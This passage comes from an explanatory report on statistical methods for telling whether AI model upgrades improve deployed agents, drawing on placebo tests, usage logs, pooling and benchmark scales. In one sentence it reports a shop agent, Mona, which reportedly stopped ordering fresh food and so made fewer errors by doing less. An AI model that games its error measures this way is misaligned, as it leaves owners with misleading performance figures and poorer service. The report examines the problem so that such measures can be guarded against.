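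*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) points out that the placebo test has no power when the required significance level is below one divided by the number of sites. A company that upgraded one site would need 19 comparison sites to reach 5%. If Andon Labs upgraded one of its seven office vending machines, it could reach only 14%, even if the new model doubled that machine's profit. A company that upgraded four sites in random order could reach 4.2%, so with few sites, randomizing the upgrade order helps more than a sophisticated analysis afterwards.

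The p-value also has a clear meaning only if the upgraded site was no more likely than the others to have an unusual season. Companies often try a new model first where things are going badly or where the staff are keenest, and either choice could produce the largest gap even if the model had no effect.

*Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (Conley and Taber, 2011) explains why adding comparison sites doesn't make the estimate itself much more precise. The estimate includes the upgraded site's random variation, which other sites can't average out. If every site's change has a standard deviation of $50, the estimate has a standard error of $58 with three comparison sites and $50 with 300.

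More comparison sites do help show how large such random changes usually are. The analyst can measure how much each site without an upgrade changed relative to the rest, and see whether the upgraded site's change stands out. Conley and Taber illustrate this with scholarship programmes in a few US states. Their method gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.19 for an estimated effect of 0.08. They found that the usual method, which assumes that many states changed their policies, gives much narrower intervals. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) likewise warns that standard methods may report effects far too often when only a few groups change.

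Other sites can be used to judge the upgraded site only if its results normally vary about as much as theirs, as *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains. A small shop's profits can swing by 40% in a month when a department store's barely move. An analyst who used department stores to judge the small shop would mistake its ordinary swings for effects of the upgrade.

With few sites, the analyst can compare periods instead. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) leaves out some of the periods before the change when choosing the weights. The gaps between the site and its blend in those periods show how far the two drift apart without the change. With six such weeks before the upgrade and six weeks after it, there are 924 ways to choose which six weeks count as "after", so the p-value can be as low as 0.1%. The test is exact only if, without an effect, every ordering of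 the gaps is equally likely. A slow trend or a run of good weeks violates that condition, so autocorrelation is a problem here too.

### False dates, unaffected outcomes and going back

An analyst can test the method on dates when nothing happened. If the method finds a $50 step on several of those dates, a $50 step at the upgrade is no evidence of an effect. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) ran this test in a study of how the style of research papers changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In AI papers, the estimated effect on the use of the word "across" was 6.10 at the real date, but 4.80 at a false date in January 2021. For em dashes, the estimates were 2.35 at the real date and 1.18 at the false one. The style was already drifting, and a single before-and-after comparison would have attributed all the drift to ChatGPT. The real date still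 gave the largest effect in 19 of 20 comparisons, which suggests that the drift sped up.

The weeks around a false date should not overlap with the real change. Zhang and Esposito used 23 April as a false date, when the supplier of Zara's model launched a new version that micro1 did not adopt. Zara's index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 at the April release. But critical failures seemed to rise by 4.0 percentage points, almost as much as at the release 11 days earlier, because the two comparisons shared two of their four batches. A shop with only 13 weeks of earlier records can fit at most one or two false dates.

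The analyst can also check an outcome that the model could not have affected but that the same confounders would affect. From May to September, complaints to micro1 about interviews fell by 10% a month relative to complaints about other technical problems. Both came from the same users through the same system, so a change in the number of users or in how they file complaints should affect both. A rise in other technical problems could also have lowered the ratio, but complaints per interview fell too, by 7% a month. In a shop, the analyst could check how many people visit the building or how often the card reader fails. If the number of visitors jumps in the same week as profits, the upgrade is probably not the main cause.

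Going back to the old version is a stronger check, because a confounder would have to start when the new model was deployed and stop when it was withdrawn. Comparing the new version's period with the average of the periods before and after it also removes the effect of a steady trend. If the invented shop had kept growing by $10 a week and had returned to the old version for weeks 27 to 39, its three 13-week periods would have averaged about $260, $390 and $520. The two periods under the old version average $390, the same as under the new one, so the apparent gain disappears.

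A government order once created such a reversal for many people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export control directive cut off all customers until 1 July. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used only Claude Opus 4.8. The outcome was the share of their *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, that a project accepted within seven days.

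Among the Fable 5 users' pull requests from Claude Code, the share that named the model fell from 82% to under 1% during the suspension and recovered only to 27% afterwards. Acceptance was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Adjusting for developers using it for only part of their work raises the estimate to 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Hua also compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when the developers had no access to Fable 5. The difference should have been close to zero but was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The design could therefore easily produce a difference larger than the 1.4 points it found for Fable 5.

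The result is reasonable evidence against a large effect on acceptance, but acceptance is a poor measure of how good a model is. The developers' projects already accepted about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 appeared, and in a sample of accepted pull requests, developers had accepted 95% of them on their own. A model that wrote better code, or finished the same code in half the time, could leave the acceptance rate unchanged. The return of Fable 5 also coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 5, a US holiday and a temporary limit on how much subscribers could use Fable 5, so it is harder to attribute changes to the model at the second switch than at the first.

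Carry-over can hide the effect of switching a shop back to the old model. If the new model found a cheaper supplier, profits might stay high after the old model returns. A fall in profits after the switch back is therefore stronger evidence that the new model helped than steady profits are that it didn't.

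## Usage records from many users

Companies that supply AI models can compare versions across millions of sessions, so luck in individual sessions hardly affects their averages. But users also change what they ask for and how they work while the models are changing, and a larger sample does not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Noise and bias

Suppose an agent completes about 80% of its tasks, and a company compares 10,000 sessions under the old version with 10,000 under the new one. If the sessions are independent, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of

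√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

With a million sessions under each version, the standard error falls to 0.06 points. Suppose users bring harder tasks after the upgrade, which lowers the success rate by two points. This *bias* stays the same however many sessions the company counts. The typical error, √(bias² + standard error²), is 2.08 points with 10,000 sessions and 2.00 points with a million, so the larger sample mainly narrows the confidence interval around an estimate that is still biased.

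A company that upgrades all its users on the same day has no comparison group. Letting users choose between versions creates one, but people may save their hardest work for the newer model, which would bias the comparison.

Users also learn with experience. An analyst might try to remove this effect by comparing people who had used the agent for one month in October with people who had used it for one month in January, but the second group joined later, and late joiners may differ from early ones. A user's length of experience is the date of use minus the date of joining, so an analyst can't compare different dates while holding both experience and joining date constant.

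Suppose success rises by one point a month among users who joined in the same month, and on any given date newer and older users do equally well. These records fit two explanations equally well. The agent may be improving by a point a month while users learn nothing, or the agent may not be improving while users learn at that rate and each month's newcomers start out a point better than the previous month's. A sudden jump at a release would be easier to interpret, since users rarely all learn something on the same day.

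### When users bring harder tasks

The *task mix*, meaning the shares of easy and hard tasks that users give a system, can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, each version receives 100 tasks:

| Tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 tasks, 90% success | 50 tasks, 95% success |
| Hard | 10 tasks, 40% success | 50 tasks, 55% success |
| All | 85% success | 75% success |

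The new version is better at both kinds of task, yet its overall success rate is ten points lower. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. It can easily happen after a good upgrade, because users who find the new version better at hard tasks will give it more of them.

The analyst can correct for this by applying both versions' success rates to the same mix of tasks. With the old mix, the new version would complete 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% of tasks, six points more than the old one. With the new mix, the old version would complete 65%, ten points less than the new one. The observed fall of ten points therefore combines a ten-point improvement with a 20-point loss from the harder mix.

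This correction requires a measure of difficulty, and the time a person would need for a task is a reasonable one. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, which studies how people use Claude, finds that success falls as that time increases. But if users also bring the new version harder tasks within the "hard" group, the 55% understates its improvement.

### How long Claude Code works alone

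Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

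The time the model spent working rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Anthropic argues that each release should have produced a sharp jump if the model's capability alone determined this time. The company suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

That is good evidence that capability was not the only cause, but weaker evidence that new models contributed little. Some users switch late, and others may need weeks to discover that a new model can handle a bigger job, so their growing trust could be a delayed effect of the upgrade.

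Working time is also a poor measure of quality, because a better model may finish the same task sooner and a stuck one may run for an hour. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

After mid-January, the longest stretches of work became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain this even if nobody changed their behaviour. If the new users produced as many stretches as the existing users, but no very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all stretches would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' stretches. The 99.9th percentile would then fall to the existing users' 99.8th percentile. Anthropic also suspects that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

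Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without their approval of each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A company that counted every interruption as a failure could therefore conclude that its agent was getting worse because its users were becoming more experienced.

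Learning may not explain all of this difference. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Following the same people over time would help separate the two explanations. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but an average of 1.7 sessions per person is too few to show how most of them changed.

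### Output at one software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They obtained very different estimates of the increase depending on the comparison:

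| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with January–April 2025 | 2.09 times as many |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 times as many |
| The same, after removing changes common to all developers in each month | 1.46 times as many |

He and colleagues use the third figure as their main estimate. It comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which is possible because developers started using AI at different times and 113 of the 564 in the main sample never appeared in the usage logs. But 36 of those 113 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI.

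The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The estimated average gain over all the months after a developer started using AI ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The two methods that compare each user only with developers who had not yet started give the lowest estimates, 14% and 18%, and neither is significant at the 5% level. By early 2026, output was rising steeply across the whole company, and these methods exclude that shared rise from the estimated gain. This removes the effects of holidays and management pressure, but it can also remove part of the gain from AI.

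None of these figures measures the effect of a model upgrade. Anthropic released three new Claude models during the study: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the average developer's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He et al. allowed for a step in output after each release, then tested the method with an invented release in August 2025. The estimated effect of the invented release was as large as those of the real ones, so the steps probably reflect growing use rather than better models.

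Developers' growing experience with AI is also hard to separate from improvements in the model. The estimated gain was 1.51 times after three months of using AI, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. Most developers started using Claude Code around the time of the June announcement, so by their ninth month many of them also had access to Opus 4.6. The increase between six and nine months could come from practice, the new model or both.

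The company's logs do not record which model each developer used. The researchers doubt that such records would show whether the models had improved, because each new model took months to spread while usage was rising. They recommend staggered rollouts, in which a company could give a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the rest. Teams that share reviewers or code would still affect each other, so it would be better to stagger the rollout by department if there are enough departments.

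He and colleagues also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most heavily. This comparison holds each engineer's general ability constant, but a busy week can cause both heavier AI use and more pull requests.

A pull request is also only a rough unit of work. In this company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code base within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so the extra bug fixes probably reflect more activity rather than worse code.

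Meanwhile, the standard for accepting code may have changed. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. A stable acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence about whether newer models write better code. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a similar design to study open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. They found faster work in the short term but more complex code in the long term, so a team that judges a tool by its first few weeks may miss the added complexity.

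### The laboratories' own measures

AI developers have started to publish records of how well agents handle their researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) groups tasks by how long a person would need and reports that success rates generally rose across several groups between January and July. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, sees no upward trend in the same chart. He estimates that agents succeeded without help 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and finds that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period.

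Both descriptions can be accurate. The 80% task length depends mainly on how agents do on short tasks, and hardly changes when they improve on long ones. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that success without help on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, a large gain but still far below 80%. With the newer data, Naam does find some growth in the 80% task length between June and October, though much less than influential forecasts predicted. The 80% task length is appropriate for someone who needs reliable agents, but it is a poor way to detect progress on difficult work.

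The rise on long tasks doesn't isolate the effect of better models either. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Success rates varied widely by task in OpenAI's breakdown. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve its models.

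If researchers moved 43 of every 100 tasks from writing that code to monitoring, the overall success rate would rise by 23 points, as much as the whole gain on two-to-four-hour tasks, without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, but half of it would explain half the gain, and OpenAI's September post lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving the October model a random sample of the tasks from March.

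The September chart also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents complete 40 of 100 tasks and fail 40, and the other 20 are too unclear to judge. The reported success rate is 50%, but if all the unclear tasks were failures, the true rate is 40%. If newer agents leave clearer records, the reported rate can fall toward 40% even though their work hasn't become worse.

Other measures from OpenAI have similar problems. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers asked for less technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI says it knows of no other human-run channel that those questions moved to. This drop is useful indirect evidence that agents were solving more problems, but better software or documentation could also have reduced the need for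 help.

Infobae reports that in an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. METR's developer trial showed that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers want than of how much they produce. The survey also compares models about two years apart, so it cannot show which release made the difference.

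Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures Claude's share of the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated the share of this work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously.

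Steady progress can look like a sudden change, such as a rise from 1% to 26% in six months, when a measure counts only work above a threshold. Suppose Claude's contribution to different tasks follows a normal distribution, and its average rises by 0.28 standard deviations each month. If Claude leads 1% of tasks in February, it would lead 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26% in the following months. The share grows faster each month because more tasks lie close to the threshold, although the average rises by the same amount.

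Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in the rating model could also affect the trend. Anthropic's internal records of Claude Code have a similar weakness. In those records, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but Claude judged both how hard each task was and whether it succeeded.

Suppose an agent completes half its tasks, and the rater recognises 90% of the successes but also accepts 10% of the failures. The measured success rate is 50%. If a new rater recognises 95% of the successes and accepts 20% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 57.5%, even though the agent's work is the same. The company can prevent this by having one fixed model rate the sessions from every month, and by asking people to check a random sample from each month without telling them the date.

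### Using known faults to test the measures

A company can estimate how small a change it could detect in its usage records by checking them around a fault whose dates it knows, such as Claude Code's quality problem in April 2026. If the success rate did not rise after Anthropic fixed the problem, the same measure would probably miss an upgrade that improved the agent by a similar amount. The recovery is easier to interpret than the decline, because the decline coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.7.

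Averages can hide a serious fault if it affects few requests. Suppose a faulty server handles 1% of requests and lowers their success rate from 80% to 40%. The overall success rate falls only from 80% to 79.6%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 157,000 independent requests before the fault and the same number after it. A large provider can collect that many, but if changes in the task mix move the success rate by a point from week to week, the fall will look like an ordinary fluctuation.

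Some users may still notice the fault at once. If the system always sends the same people to the faulty server, they lose half their successful sessions while everyone else is unaffected. A few hundred complaints can therefore be accurate even when the company's overall figures look normal.

Comparing servers makes the fault much easier to find. About 20 requests before and 20 after would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 40% on the affected server. But if the company checks 1,000 servers at the 5% level, it should expect about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, it would need a stricter threshold, and therefore roughly 60 requests before and 60 after on each server.

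Improvements on one kind of task can be hard to see in the overall success rate. If a new version raises the success rate from 40% to 80% on a kind of task that makes up 1% of use, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. People who depend on that kind of task would notice a major upgrade, so a company should report results for separate kinds of work as well as the average.

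## Estimating a capability trend from combined evidence

Gains too small to detect at any one upgrade can still add up to a detectable trend over many. An analyst with results from several versions can fit a line through all of them instead of comparing each version with the one before.

### A line through ten versions

Suppose a company runs ten successive model versions once each, and each version improves the average result by 0.3 standard deviations of a single run. The difference between two neighbouring versions has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations. The expected *z*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, is therefore 0.3 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.2, which is too small to distinguish the gain from noise.

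For a line through all ten results, the standard error of the slope is

1 ÷ √((1 − 5.5)² + (2 − 5.5)² + … + (10 − 5.5)²) = 1 ÷ √82.5 ≈ 0.11

The expected *z* is now 0.3 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 2.7. An analyst would detect the trend at the 5% level 78% of the time if they already knew the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of the time if they had to estimate it from the same ten runs. Comparing only the first version with the tenth gives a *z* of 1.9, so the eight runs in between make the trend easier to detect. Fitting the line to five versions instead of ten gives a *z* of only 0.9.

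The line doesn't show which version brought the gain. A single jump of two standard deviations at the sixth version, and no other change, would give the same expected slope as nine gains of 0.3 standard deviations each.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the task and scaffold stay the same. If better instructions add 0.2 at each release and the model adds only 0.1, the line looks the same as if the model had added all 0.3. If customers become harder to serve by 0.3 at each release, the line is flat even though the models are improving.

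Shared shocks, such as a busy season, can also distort the slope. If a boom raises each of the last three results by one standard deviation, it adds 0.13 to the slope, nearly half the true trend. Running all ten versions over the same months would avoid this, but a company that upgrades a single shop runs them one after another.

Inherited state makes neighbouring results resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and fades with distance, the *z* for the line falls from 2.7 to 2.0. In the extreme case, where each version inherits all of its predecessor's good or bad luck and adds its own, the best possible *z* is 0.9. An analyst who treated the runs as independent in that case would report a significant rise or fall 54% of the time even if all ten versions were identical.

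### Trends in real work

An experiment can meet these assumptions much better than a shop can. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI, and gave them professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. For each year later that a model was released, tasks took about 8% less time (p ≈ 0.04). At that rate, two models released three months apart would differ by only 2%, which is too small to detect with 40 people per model.

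Everyone used the same custom website, so changes in the scaffold cannot explain the trend. But Merali assigned the group without AI to November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, so part of the slope may reflect having an AI model at all rather than having a newer one. Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators and 13 models, found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training made translators 12.3% faster. That supports a gradual improvement, although more than computing power changes between versions.

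Combining several upgrades does not always reveal a gain. Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026. The share of their pull requests that projects accepted within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points on average (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). Acceptance again had little room to rise, because 84% of these developers had every pull request accepted in the week before they switched. Over six upgrades, the number of accepted pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who did not switch, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a gain of 5% per upgrade is still possible.

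### Separating the model from everything else

Most companies don't have ten comparable runs of one shop, but they may have a few results from each of several deployments. A statistical model can combine them by treating each result as a sum:

result = deployment effect + scaffold effect + sensitivity × model capability + run-level noise + error

*Sensitivity* is how much the result improves when the model's capability rises by one unit. Each term needs data that can separate it from the others:

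| Term | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
| Deployment effect, such as location and customers | The same version and scaffold at several sites |
| Scaffold effect | Different scaffolds with the same version |
| Model capability | Benchmark scores on a common scale |
| Sensitivity | Several versions at the same site with the same scaffold |
| Run-level noise | Repeated runs of one version from the same starting state |
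| Error | Many separate results within one run |

Seasons need a further term, which the analyst can estimate only if different versions or sites operate at the same time.

Sensitivity can differ between outcomes of the same work. In Merali's 2025 experiment, people with newer models finished sooner, but the quality of their work did not improve, even though models with more training compute produced better work on their own. An analyst who measured only the quality of the assisted work would estimate a sensitivity near zero.

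Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted a related statistical model to nearly 30,000 attempts by agents at tasks from nine benchmarks, and did a similar analysis of 13 other benchmarks. They calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences rather than the conditions of the test. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems of model and scaffold, but for models alone it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

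The difference arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With unlimited tasks, the highest possible reliability for ranking models on one benchmark is

variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance in fit ÷ number of scaffolds)

The variance in fit measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on the benchmarks they studied. Similarly, another year of a shop's sales with one scaffold would not show how well the new model would do with another scaffold.

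### Partial pooling

An analyst could estimate the effect of an upgrade separately at each deployment, but the estimates for small deployments would be very noisy. Treating all deployments as one would reduce the noise but ignore real differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that moves each deployment's estimate towards the average, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) notes that engineers have used it for truck fleets and wind farms.

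In the simplest case, the estimate for one deployment is

*w* × its own result + (1 − *w*) × the average of all deployments

where

*w* = (true spread)² ÷ ((true spread)² + (standard error of its own result)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the upgrade's real effects across deployments. Suppose the upgrade raises profit by 8% on average, with a true spread of 10 percentage points. A small shop measures a fall of 20%, with a standard error of 30 points. Its weight *w* is 0.1, so its estimated effect is a gain of 5.2%. If a much larger deployment shows the same fall with a standard error of 5 points, its weight is 0.8 and its estimated effect is a fall of 14.4%.

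Two or three deployments are too few to estimate the true spread well, so the analyst has to assume a value. Assuming a spread of 30 points instead of 10 would change the small shop's estimate from a gain of 5.2% to a loss of 6%. Partial pooling also can't separate the effects of changes that always occurred together. Hardy and colleagues point out that the analyst's prior assumptions will still produce an estimate in such cases, but the data don't support it.

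Researchers can test whether pooling helps by checking whether a pooled model predicts results left out of the fitting better than an unpooled one does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial with five tasks, used this test to compare versions of its statistical model with and without pooling across tasks, and chose a pooled one.

### Updating a forecast with live results

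The analyst can combine a benchmark forecast with live results in a similar way, weighting each by one divided by its variance. Suppose benchmarks suggest that a new version will raise profit by 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One live run then shows a fall of 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The combined estimate is

(10 ÷ 5² − 20 ÷ 40²) ÷ (1 ÷ 5² + 1 ÷ 40²) ≈ 9.5%

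The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 5² + 1 ÷ 40²) ≈ 5.0 points. A run that loses a fifth of the profit lowers the estimate by only half a point, because the forecast has 64 times as much weight as the run. One noisy run, like a single win or loss, should barely change a well-supported estimate.

If ten independent deployments lose 20% on average, the standard deviation of that average is 40 ÷ √10 ≈ 12.6 points. The combined estimate falls to 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Bringing the estimate down to zero would take 32 deployments with the same average loss. These results depend heavily on the forecast's standard deviation of 5 points, which is justified only if benchmarks predict profits that well.

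### Scoring events instead of profit

A run has only one final profit, but it contains many events that people can score to calculate rates, such as errors per 100 actions or human rescues per week. If the old version makes four errors per 100 actions and the new one makes three, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 5,300 independent actions per version. A shop agent that takes 50 actions a day would need 106 days under each version.

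However, actions on the same day share the same customers, stock and problems. If *m* related events have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be if they were independent. With 50 actions a day and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the shop needs about 366 days per version instead of 106.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but accounting for the correlation between attempts at the same task raises it to 0.073. That implies a correlation of about 0.4, so the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 47 independent ones.

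The correction also applies to whole deployments. If the ten that lost 20% had a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they used the same scaffold and ran in the same season, they would count as 2.7 independent deployments, and the combined estimate would be 8.8% instead of 5.9%.

Scoring events does not remove run-level noise. In the earlier example of a run with 2,500 decisions, lasting luck correlates the decisions at 0.038, so they count as only about 26 independent ones. Scoring events helps most when the events depend less on lasting luck than profit does. For example, an expensive supplier lowers profit every week but has little effect on how often the agent sends an invoice to the wrong person.

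Fewer errors don't always mean better results. Suppose the old version makes 40 errors that cost $2 each, while the new version makes ten such errors and one that costs $500. The number of errors falls from 40 to 11, but their total cost rises from $80 to $520. An agent can also avoid errors by doing less, as when Mona reportedly stopped ordering fresh food for the café. Staff may rescue an agent less often because it has improved, or because they have stopped checking its work.

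To guard against this, a company can weight errors by their cost, count missed opportunities as errors, and check across past runs whether the event score predicts profit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also warns that one weakness can severely limit an agent's usefulness even as its overall scores rise. For an agent running a shop, failing to pay the rent could be such a weakness.

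### Putting benchmarks on one scale

To use benchmarks as a measure of capability over many versions, an analyst has to connect tests that different models took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks and 179 models with the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%.

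Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose two benchmarks both have α = 0.1. On the easier one, model A scores 73% and model B scores 88%, which puts B ten units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C ten units above B. C is therefore 20 units above A, although A and C were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice, the analyst estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores.

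Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any predicted score, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a current version of this approach, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also gives a 90% interval for every other model's position relative to these two.

Some benchmarks distinguish models much better than others. In Epoch AI's example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, an increase from 140 to 150 on the capability scale raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Any benchmark becomes less informative as models approach a perfect score. In a simplified model from the LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor*, the capability estimate for a future model is 161.6 ± 0.75 at one hypothetical score, but 176 ± 4 at a score of 95% on the same benchmark.

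A linked scale makes the overall trend easier to see. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Changes in the trend are harder to detect. In simulated data without any acceleration, their method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Given their overall capability, Claude models scored higher than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations to predict scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their other scores. With linear methods, three measures of capability predicted these scores slightly better than one, but with another family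 of methods, one measure did better. This is modest evidence for using several measures. Still, running a shop depends on skills such as resisting dishonest customers, which a general scale may not capture.

### How well benchmarks predict live results

The capability scores from Ho and colleagues explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. But time horizons also come from fixed tests, so this result provides little evidence about live deployments. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that a benchmark gives every model the same prompts, whereas real users change what they ask next in response to a model's answers.

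Studies of live use find anything from almost no relationship with other evaluations to a fairly strong one. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked ten models by which code suggestions developers preferred during their own work. This ranking had a correlation of at most 0.1 with most fixed coding benchmarks, and 0.62 with an existing ranking based on people's preferences in coding chats. With only ten models, however, a correlation of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.7, so the true relationship with those benchmarks could be strong.

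*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall scores for proposed business strategies and the strategies' results in live A/B tests. This shows that pre-launch scores can predict live results, but the scores were for strategies, not model versions. In Hua's six model upgrades with published scores, the new models scored 5 to 18 percentage points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, but none of the changes in the acceptance rate were significant.

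*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, by Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026), provides the most direct evidence. They wanted to predict how changes to an AI assistant would affect *engagement*, or how much people use it. They scored each candidate version's answers to a fixed set of conversations, then used past A/B tests to learn how those scores relate to live engagement. They applied the resulting formula unchanged to eight later experiments, which included 113 comparisons.

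| | Raw score | Formula learned from past tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear change | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result too uncertain to tell | 17 | 17 |

Much of the improvement came from adding to the formula whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. For models in the same tier, the formula was right in 25 of 42 predictions and the raw score in 23 of 40, so learning from past tests may not have helped. Many ordinary upgrades probably resemble these same-tier comparisons more than a change of tier. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may return to ask again after a poor answer.

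### When the forecast drowns out the evidence

One objection to combining live results with benchmarks is that the benchmarks mostly determine the estimate. In the earlier example, ten deployments lost a fifth of their profit on average, and the analyst still expected a gain of 5.9%. If the benchmarks measure the wrong skills, the analyst could miss a harmful upgrade for years.

The objection is correct when the analyst simply assumes that benchmark gains carry over to profits. The solution is to estimate the link from past upgrades and let the data show that it is weak:

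live gain = link × benchmark gain + deviation at this deployment

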